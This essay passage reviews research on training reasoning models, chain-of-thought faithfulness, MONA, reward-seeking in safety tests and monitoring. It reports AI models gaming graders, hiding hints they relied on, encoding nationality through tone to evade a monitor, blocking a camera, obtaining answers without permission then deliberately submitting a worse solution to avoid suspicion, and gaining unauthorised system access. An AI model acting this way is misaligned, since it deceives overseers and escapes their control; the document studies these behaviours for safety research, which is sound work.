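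David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. In a case close to his own example, a woman supports each of her country's wars when it begins and later concludes that it was unjust, while a friend judges the same wars correctly from the start. When the next war begins, she should defer to the friend. If she relies on her own judgement so that she can understand the matter for herself, she knowingly accepts a greater risk of supporting the killing of innocent people, and the victims could reasonably complain. Enoch grants that a person who defers lacks something valuable, but thinks avoiding serious wrongs to others matters more.

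The example is also a partial answer to McGrath, because the woman's later judgement gives her evidence that her friend is more reliable. A user could likewise compare an AI adviser's recommendations with what he thinks a year later. That would be slow, though, and a persuasive adviser might change the judgement he uses to check it.

Enoch's argument works best when other people bear the risk. Maya's friend is unlikely to do something terrible either way, and thinking about what she owes Maya is part of being a friend, so she has more reason to follow Hills. But a hospital manager deciding which patients get ventilators should care less about personal understanding and more about whether the decision is right.

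Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, reaches a conclusion closer to Hills's. Khalili argues that opaque systems suit people who do not care about the reasons for decisions that affect their lives, and that such people fail to develop their moral capacities. If Khalili assumes that everyone who uses an opaque system is indifferent to reasons, the argument is too hasty, because a conscientious manager could use one out of a belief that the patients' lives matter more than the manager's own understanding. However, Khalili doesn't require users to understand the computation, only what using the system will mean for their lives.

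### Whether the adviser needs good motives

A friend who secretly wants the user out of the office on Monday might give an excellent argument for going to Maya's party. If the user considers the argument and finds it convincing, the friend's motive doesn't make it weaker. Hills has no objection to advice that people assess for themselves, and an adviser can give such advice without good motives as long as the arguments are good.

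Motives matter more when the user can't assess the advice. A financial adviser who earns a commission may recommend the right pension today, but a client who knows about the commission has a reason to doubt the next recommendation. Motives also matter more when an AI model acts for its user, since nobody may check its reasons before it acts. What a model's good behaviour reveals about its motives is also a safety question. Whether today's models have motives is disputed, but the process that produces their advice may differ from the reasons they write.

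The dilemmas of Park and colleagues illustrate how little a user can learn from reasons they agree with. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote four replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of two decisions and two values. Readers generally recognised the intended value even when it supported the less obvious decision. A user who trusts whichever reply mentions loyalty to friends could therefore decide either to go to the party or to stay home. A sensible precaution is to ask for the best case for the other option before deciding.

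The man whose chatbot mentioned the will can therefore go to the hospital, because he has better reasons of his own. He should be more cautious about taking its advice on a question where he has no view, because it has shown poor judgment about what matters and he would have little else to go on.

### Scoring moral reasoning

Developers can test for this more systematically. *MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's written reasoning as well as its verdict. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts for what a good answer should include or avoid. In one scenario, someone has to choose between refilling a water filter shared with housemates and getting to work on time. A good answer has to identify the conflict between those obligations. Other criteria cover how well the model weighs the considerations and whether its recommendation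 is useful and harmless.

The models tested in 2025 were generally better at avoiding harmful recommendations than at weighing considerations logically, so testing only their verdicts would have made them look better at moral reasoning than they were. Larger models were not reliably better, and results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well a model would reason about moral questions. A separate set of 150 examples asked models to reason within five ethical theories. They did better with some of these, notably Kant's and a form of utilitarianism that judges each act by its consequences.

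Such a test would catch the chatbot that brought up the will, because experts would be unlikely to list the inheritance among the main reasons for visiting a sick father. But it relies on experts to decide which considerations count, and people who reject the experts' moral outlook may not accept the scores. It also grades written reasoning, so a model could learn to mention everything on the experts' list and still reach its verdict some other way.

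## Training mathematical models on answers or on steps

*MoReBench* grades the written reasoning of models after training. Developers can also use such grades during training to reward a model for reasoning that scores well, or they can reward it only for correct answers. Most of the evidence about which works better comes from mathematics, where people can check both the answer and each step.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

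Suppose two coaches each have 12 rows of 4 seats, all taken. At the first stop, 8 passengers get off. How many are still on board? Each coach carried 48 people, so together they carried 96, and 88 remain.

A model could also reach 88 by making two mistakes. It doubles 48 but doesn't carry the 1, which gives 86. It then subtracts 8, borrowing a ten without reducing the tens digit, which gives 88. With three coaches, the same mistakes would give 126 instead of 136.

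Outcome supervision rewards a model for correct final answers, while process supervision rewards it for reasoning steps that a judge approves. In the table, a correct answer gets an outcome reward of 1. The process reward is the share of correct steps, as in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small models.

| Solution | Results of the three steps | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
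| No mistakes | 48, 96, 88 | 1 | 1 |
| Two mistakes that cancel out | 48, 86, 88 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One mistake, in the last step | 48, 96, 98 | 0 | 0.67 |

In a common form of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely. With outcome rewards, training encourages the flawless solution and the one with two mistakes equally. With process rewards, the average is 0.67, so training discourages the solution with two mistakes.

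Developers can also mix the rewards, giving the process a weight of λ and the outcome a weight of 1 − λ. The solution with two mistakes then gets 1 − 2λ/3, and the solution with one gets 2λ/3. These are equal when λ is 0.75, so an equal mixture would still give the solution with two mistakes the higher reward.

### Early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They started from a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Another wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those with the right answer, whatever their steps. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in each model's solutions to 200 test problems it had answered correctly.

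| | Imitating human solutions | Rewarding right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Right answers with a faulty step | 11.4% | 19.8% |

The raters often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw lowers the rates in the last row to 4.8 and 7.9 per cent, and counting those that either saw raises them to 18.0 and 31.7 per cent. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the model that learned from answers had the higher rate either way.

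In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to say how many masks he uses in two days. The model that learned from answers correctly worked out 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer is right and so is the arithmetic, but a child learning from this solution would be baffled. (Uesato and colleagues chose it as a particularly bad example.)

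The researchers also trained reward models, separate networks that score solutions. One was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores matched human judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time and the correctness of the final answers only 77 per cent of the time. Recognising a sound step may be easier for such a network than solving the problem. When they trained the solution-writing model on these scores instead of directly on right answers, its rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Rewarding answers can therefore improve the steps too, at least in mathematics, where a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer.

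*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more human labour. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels then chose the best of many solutions that another model had written for each problem. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

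The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which could have explained the gap between them. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and the one trained on step labels again did better. This makes sense, because step labels show where a long solution went wrong, whereas a label on the final answer shows only that there was a mistake somewhere.

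Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it produced better answers as well as reasoning that people could endorse. But they never used their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they scored the reward model's choices by final answer alone. The experiment shows that checking steps is a good way to pick right answers, but not that it produces models that reason well.

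### Training on answers alone

Despite these results, rewarding answers became the best-known way to train reasoning models in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 solutions to each question. The model earned a reward if software found that its final answer matched the known one or that its code passed test cases. It also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but none for what the reasoning contained. Its score on AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

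DeepSeek's researchers had two reasons for not grading the model's reasoning. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They had also found that models learn to exploit weaknesses in a learned reward model, earning high scores without doing what the designers wanted, which developers call reward hacking. A program that compares the model's answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit than a network that judges whether algebra looks sound.

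R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for the public, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### Grading proofs

Rewarding the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and a model could earn the reward by repeating it. Ten months after R1, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs from other sources as correct.

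Their remedy was to train a verifier, a language model that lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward depended on how close its score was to theirs:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This recreated the original problem in the verifier, which could reach the right score for the wrong reason. If a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step is wrong, a verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the second step still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96,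 and its scores stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so the figures would not reflect any errors it missed.

The proof-writing model's reward then depended 76 per cent on the proof and 24 per cent on how accurately the model assessed it, so claiming that a bad proof was good lowered the reward. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

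### Practice in late 2026

Published training methods now use both kinds of reward, but the best-known ones still mostly reward answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that prominent recipes, such as those for R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model, still don't use step-by-step rewards. Companies may use different training methods that they don't publish.

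Researchers are trying to add feedback on the steps without losing the reliability of a checked answer, which *VeriGate* (2026) describes as its central challenge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a simple method in which a model that writes code earns extra reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. If the coaches used this rule, they would score the flawless solution above the one with two mistakes and give nothing for the answer 98, however good the reasoning.

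Step labels can also come from formal verification. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose. These labels are cheaper than expert opinion and don't depend on a language model's judgement. But Lean can only label steps that a person or program has translated into Lean, so this method is little help with most reasoning outside mathematics.

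### Steps that may not have produced the answer

All these methods grade what the model writes, which may leave out what decided the answer, as when Claude described carrying the 1.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models disclose what influences their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models relied on hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

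Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another that the model had chosen it before. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Models mentioned stolen answer keys far more often than their own supposed earlier answer.

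R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime, so neither figure is a fixed property of R1. A rough keyword search found that models mentioned hints in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

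The defence of omissions in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* is weaker here, because the omitted hint is what changed the answer.

Other researchers have trained models on steps that make no sense. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found that models trained on steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Puduppully and colleagues used computer-generated school problems, such as how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have in total. A program can check every step against the quantities it should use. The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of right answers, which would be about 15 for a model that always answered zero.

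| Steps in the training examples | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Copied from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The copied steps are less alarming than they sound. The model still got 81.7 per cent right, but it would have done slightly better writing no steps at all, so it was evidently solving the easy problems some other way, without relying on the steps it wrote. (Valmeekam's result disagrees, possibly because the tasks were different.) More strangely, the scrambled steps did help, though no reader could follow them. On 15-operation problems, a model that wrote them was right three times as often as one that wrote nothing, which shows that text can help a model compute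 even when nobody could check it as an argument.

Even for the model trained only on correct steps, the share of right answers that came with invalid steps rose from 0.5 per cent on problems with 15 operations to 31.6 per cent on problems with 23, a length absent from its training data. In about half of the invalid cases at 23 operations, the layout and arithmetic were fine but the model had used the wrong quantity, which a reader would notice only by going back to the problem. Much larger models may behave differently, and an invalid written step does not prove that the internal computation was wrong.

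Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran similar tests on 100 medical exam questions with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each step of reasoning, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on. When the researchers blanked out that part and asked again, the answer changed for only about 10 per cent of steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't rely on their stated reasoning, because a good doctor could often diagnose a textbook case with one of its several telltale symptoms missing.

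The results with hints are harder to excuse. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. A model's explanation should mention the hint if the model relied on it, even though it may be reasonable to treat the hint as information from the user. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half the cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left it out would see a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis and no sign that it came from the hint.

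### Approving each step in advance

Mathematics suits outcome supervision because bad steps seldom help a model reach the right answer, but in other fields they may help it earn reward. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is rewarded for users' reported satisfaction and learns to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and rewarding the process where it does not.

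Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea for AI agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

An early action can therefore earn credit by making a later trick possible, even if no overseer understands the connection. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and substitutes a judgement:

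reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer on its own. It has no reason to prepare a trick for later, because the step that prepares the trick would get no reward from its later success.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

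- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, for instance ones that all had the same answer, which bad code could pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, more thorough tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not notice. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
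- A simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The loan model's summaries would have passed process supervision as people usually imagine it, because every sentence was acceptable to the monitor. To reveal the trick, the researchers had to change the nationality and leave everything else the same.

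MONA also blocks good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. An overseer who mistook move 37 for a blunder would have given it low approval, and AlphaGo would have learned to avoid the move no matter how many games it won. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to reach with their method. They still expect MONA agents to surpass people at some tasks, because judging a proposal is easier than thinking of it. The overseer could also consult a research team before giving approval.

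Giving up move 37 would not have been worthwhile, because the rules of Go define winning perfectly and a bad move can lose only a game. Giving up such surprises makes more sense for an agent that handles a company's money and is rewarded according to a profit figure, since a strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or fraudulent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose possible harms they considered limited. They wanted developers to have the method ready for more capable systems.

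### Reasoning that pleases the judge

A model rewarded for steps a judge likes may just learn what judges like. It could write cautious, orderly steps while getting its answer some other way, and those steps would then be less informative than R1-Zero's hard-to-read mix of two languages. MONA doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

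Farquhar and colleagues reply that deception within a single step is usually easier to detect than deception spread over many. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to assess properly. That is practical for a line of algebra, but a single email can be hard to assess if its effect depends on what the recipient does next.

Another reply is to check the judge, as the meta-verifier does, or to use one that style can't influence, such as Lean, which checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of its elegance. Where neither is possible, developers can keep some of the reasoning out of the grading. DeepSeek did this in part with R1. It judged helpfulness only by the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it also checked the reasoning for harmful content.

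Developers can also monitor a model without training it to satisfy the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills some bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to spread. Their own loan experiment doesn't fit this comparison neatly. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and signalled it through the tone, probably because earlier training had already taught it not to mention nationality.

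## AI models that pass safety tests for reasons no one can confirm

A model that has learned to please its judge behaves just like one that has learned what the judge was meant to teach, as long as the judge makes no mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin always was during training, and nobody could have told the difference without moving the coin.

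Safety tests have the same weakness. Developers put a model in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does. They hope to get alignment assurance, meaning evidence that the model will also behave as intended in situations where nobody has tested it. That depends on the model's aims. (An "aim" here is only the pattern that best predicts what a model does when two goals conflict. It needn't involve feelings.)

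### Two models with the same results

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be one of two kinds. An aligned model does what its developers intend. An approval-seeking model does whatever it expects its grader to reward, the grader being the person or program that scores it. An aligned model would pass the developer's safety tests with a probability of 98 per cent, and an approval-seeking one with a probability of 96 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update on evidence, the developer multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by the ratio of these probabilities:

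new odds = old odds × P(result | aligned) / P(result | approval-seeking)

When the model passes, the odds that it is aligned rise from 1 to about 1.02, or from a probability of 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. Passing ten independent sets of such tests would raise the probability only to 55 per cent. Suppose the developer then finds a test in which the grader rewards the opposite of what the developer wants. The table continues the example with more invented figures.

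| Result | Probability if aligned | Probability if approval-seeking | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | | | 50% |
| Passes the ordinary tests | 98% | 96% | 50.5% |
| Then does what the developers want | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Or does what the grader rewards | 10% | 90% | 10% |

One test on which the two kinds of model differ is far more useful than any number of tests on which they agree. Similarly, the ten images on which two X-ray models differed were more useful than the other 990.

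The ordinary tests are still useful. If a careless model would pass only 5 per cent of the time and an aligned one almost always would, a pass makes the careless model about 20 times less likely relative to the aligned one. After n passes with no failures, we can also be 95 per cent confident that the model's failure rate on similar tests is below about 3/n, but an approval-seeking model would seldom fail them either. If a flawed grader sometimes marks down the right behaviour, an aligned model will lose marks that an approval-seeking one keeps, so a pass can even count slightly against the model being aligned.

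### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, built a test on which the two kinds of model should behave differently. They avoided stating in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and users prefer another, because a capable model might not believe this, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers hoped to see.

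Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of documents set in a fictional world. A language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, company memos and training manuals. In one version of this world, the automated grader that scores OpenAI's models gives higher marks to code that builds lists with a compact expression, while users prefer a longer loop. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents never showed AI models acting on the preferences, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

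The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated the gap:

gap = share using the compact form when the grader rewards it − share using it when users prefer it

If the shares were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points, and the model would be siding with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers used a logarithmic version of the gap, because a share already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further. The choice of style has no right answer, so a large gap can't come from a belief that one style is better.

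Both copies need documents about two parties with opposite preferences. An earlier attempt used documents about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured the compact form, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and used the compact form. It was still trying to please the leadership, but the measurement made it look obedient to the law.

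To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and the leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

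In another experiment, on honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one rewarding completed tasks and the other preferring honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
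| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any documents, the later version broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the 9 per cent figure is more revealing. The model became honest when it had reason to expect a reward for honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task. To a developer who saw only that result, the model would have looked almost perfectly honest.

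The versions of o3 in this experiment had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They come from one training run of a model that is now old, and from coding tasks, where training puts the most pressure on models to satisfy a grader. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the researchers cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. With this method, they also can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, which could matter a great deal once no one is grading it.

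Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated in their reasoning about what a hypothetical grader would check. In another case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

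### Why more varied training may not help

Developers usually correct a model that relies on a shortcut by training it on more varied data. If an X-ray model relies on the mark left by one hospital's scanner, they can add images from hospitals where the mark doesn't predict disease. A model that seeks its grader's approval is harder to correct this way. The grader gives the reward, so approval predicts the reward perfectly during training, whatever data the developers add.

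More varied training may even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, an essay that reasons from a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that such training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose, to simplify, that a developer can train a model on 10,000 practice tasks. A habit that helps with only one kind of task can be rewarded 1,000 times if the tasks are split evenly among ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can be rewarded 10,000 times in either case. Each time a habit is rewarded, the model uses it more often, which creates more chances for reward, so an early advantage grows.

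In the essay's toy model, approval-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. For each tenfold drop in its initial probability, the variety of tasks must grow by a roughly constant factor for it to still dominate. Nobody has measured that factor for a real model.

The argument is incomplete because trying to do what the developers intend is also useful in all 10,000 tasks, so variety alone doesn't favor approval-seeking. Approval-seeking has an advantage in tasks where the grader is wrong. If 200 of the 10,000 tasks reward code that passes a faulty check, an approval-seeking model can collect those rewards and an aligned model will often miss them. Developers therefore have more to gain from correcting their graders than from making training less varied, which would bring back the ordinary shortcuts.

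### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that avoided siding with the grader over users because they thought the conflict was a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. But frequent suspicion would make test results much harder to read. Suppose an older model seldom suspects a test and breaks the rules in 40 per cent of a developer's test scenarios. A newer model breaks them in only 3 per cent, but in 96 per cent of the scenarios its written reasoning raises the possibility that someone is testing it. (These figures are invented.)

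The fall from 40 to 3 per cent may mean that the developer's training worked, that the new model is better at recognising when it is being watched, or both. The tests measure how likely the model is to behave well when it suspects a test, but the public needs to know how likely it is to behave well when it does not. The developers of the pneumonia model had a similar problem, since they had measured deaths under usual care but needed to know how likely patients were to die if sent home.

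Developers could look only at the cases in which the model raised no suspicion of being tested, but when it raises suspicion in 96 per cent of cases, only 40 of every 1,000 remain. A model that passes all 40 could still have a failure rate of about 7 per cent. It may also have suspected a test in some of those cases without writing it down.

None of this shows that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. A careful model might mention the possibility of a test without believing it, then act as it would have anyway. If the model were equally suspicious in real use, its good behaviour in tests might well carry over, although that suspicion would be an odd basis for a safety case.

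A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly and they were on the open internet. The incidents show why developers should be wary of excusing bad behaviour in a test on the ground that the model knew it was a test.

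Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Such searches give some evidence about behaviour outside planned tests, but they find only what the searchers can recognise.

### A conclusion that reviewers accepted for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It covered models that existed in July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to get past Anthropic's checks unnoticed. This claim matters because, if a model could hide its misbehaviour, the fact that nobody had seen any would be little evidence that there was none.

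Anthropic also claims that severe, widespread misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, about earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are independent, since four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would together divide them by 16. But if several of the arguments assume that Anthropic would have noticed hidden misbehaviour, an error in that assumption could undermine all of those arguments at once. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and greater awareness of being evaluated among the report's limitations.

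Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

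The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found serious faults, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They said they would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence showed that the model wasn't capable enough.

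This resembles the US Supreme Court upholding the tax bill in Gowran's case for a reason the tax board had not given. A tax bill is finished once someone has paid it, however, whereas a company may carry a safety conclusion over to its next model. Whether it can do so depends on which reason was the good one. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is

P(would try) × P(could succeed if it tried)

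In the table, the evidence about the model's aims is either weak, so that no one can put the chance of its trying below one in five, or strong enough to put it at one in 1,000. (These figures are invented too.)

| Chance of success if the model tried | Risk with weak evidence about aims | Risk with strong evidence about aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (today's model) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 million |
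| 1 in 10 (a later model) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

With today's model, both columns give a low risk, so someone who cared only about the conclusion could ignore the difference. With the later model, weak evidence about aims leaves a risk of one in 50, although nothing has made its aims worse. Similarly, an employer who trusts a new clerk only because the clerk has no key to the safe has learned nothing that would help decide whether to hand one over.

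METR's other work suggests that limited capability will not be a good argument for long. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for developers who rely on a model's limited capability, because they need to be able to tell when it is no longer limited.

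### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether it is aligned or seeking approval, even if its behaviour cannot. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that estimates from a network's internal numbers whether they represent a particular idea, such as "something is grading this". They can then weaken that idea and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Højmark and colleagues summarise two such results that Anthropic has published. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The Fable 5 result is stronger because it shows that the representation influenced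 what the model did, but it doesn't establish the model's motive. A student who knows how examiners mark essays will write differently for that reason and may also care about the subject.

Such tools become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these methods on models in use, though Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar move away from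 full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

An unreliable monitor could still provide useful evidence. If one raised an alarm for 60 per cent of approval-seeking models and 5 per cent of aligned ones, its silence would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent after the ordinary tests. An alarm would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

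The monitor's real rates are hard to determine. Researchers can measure them on models deliberately trained to seek approval, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three test models, but a model that picked up the tendency by itself may represent it differently. A translation of internal activity into text may also be plausible without being faithful, a problem that written reasoning already has. And a monitor becomes less useful if developers train the model to satisfy it.

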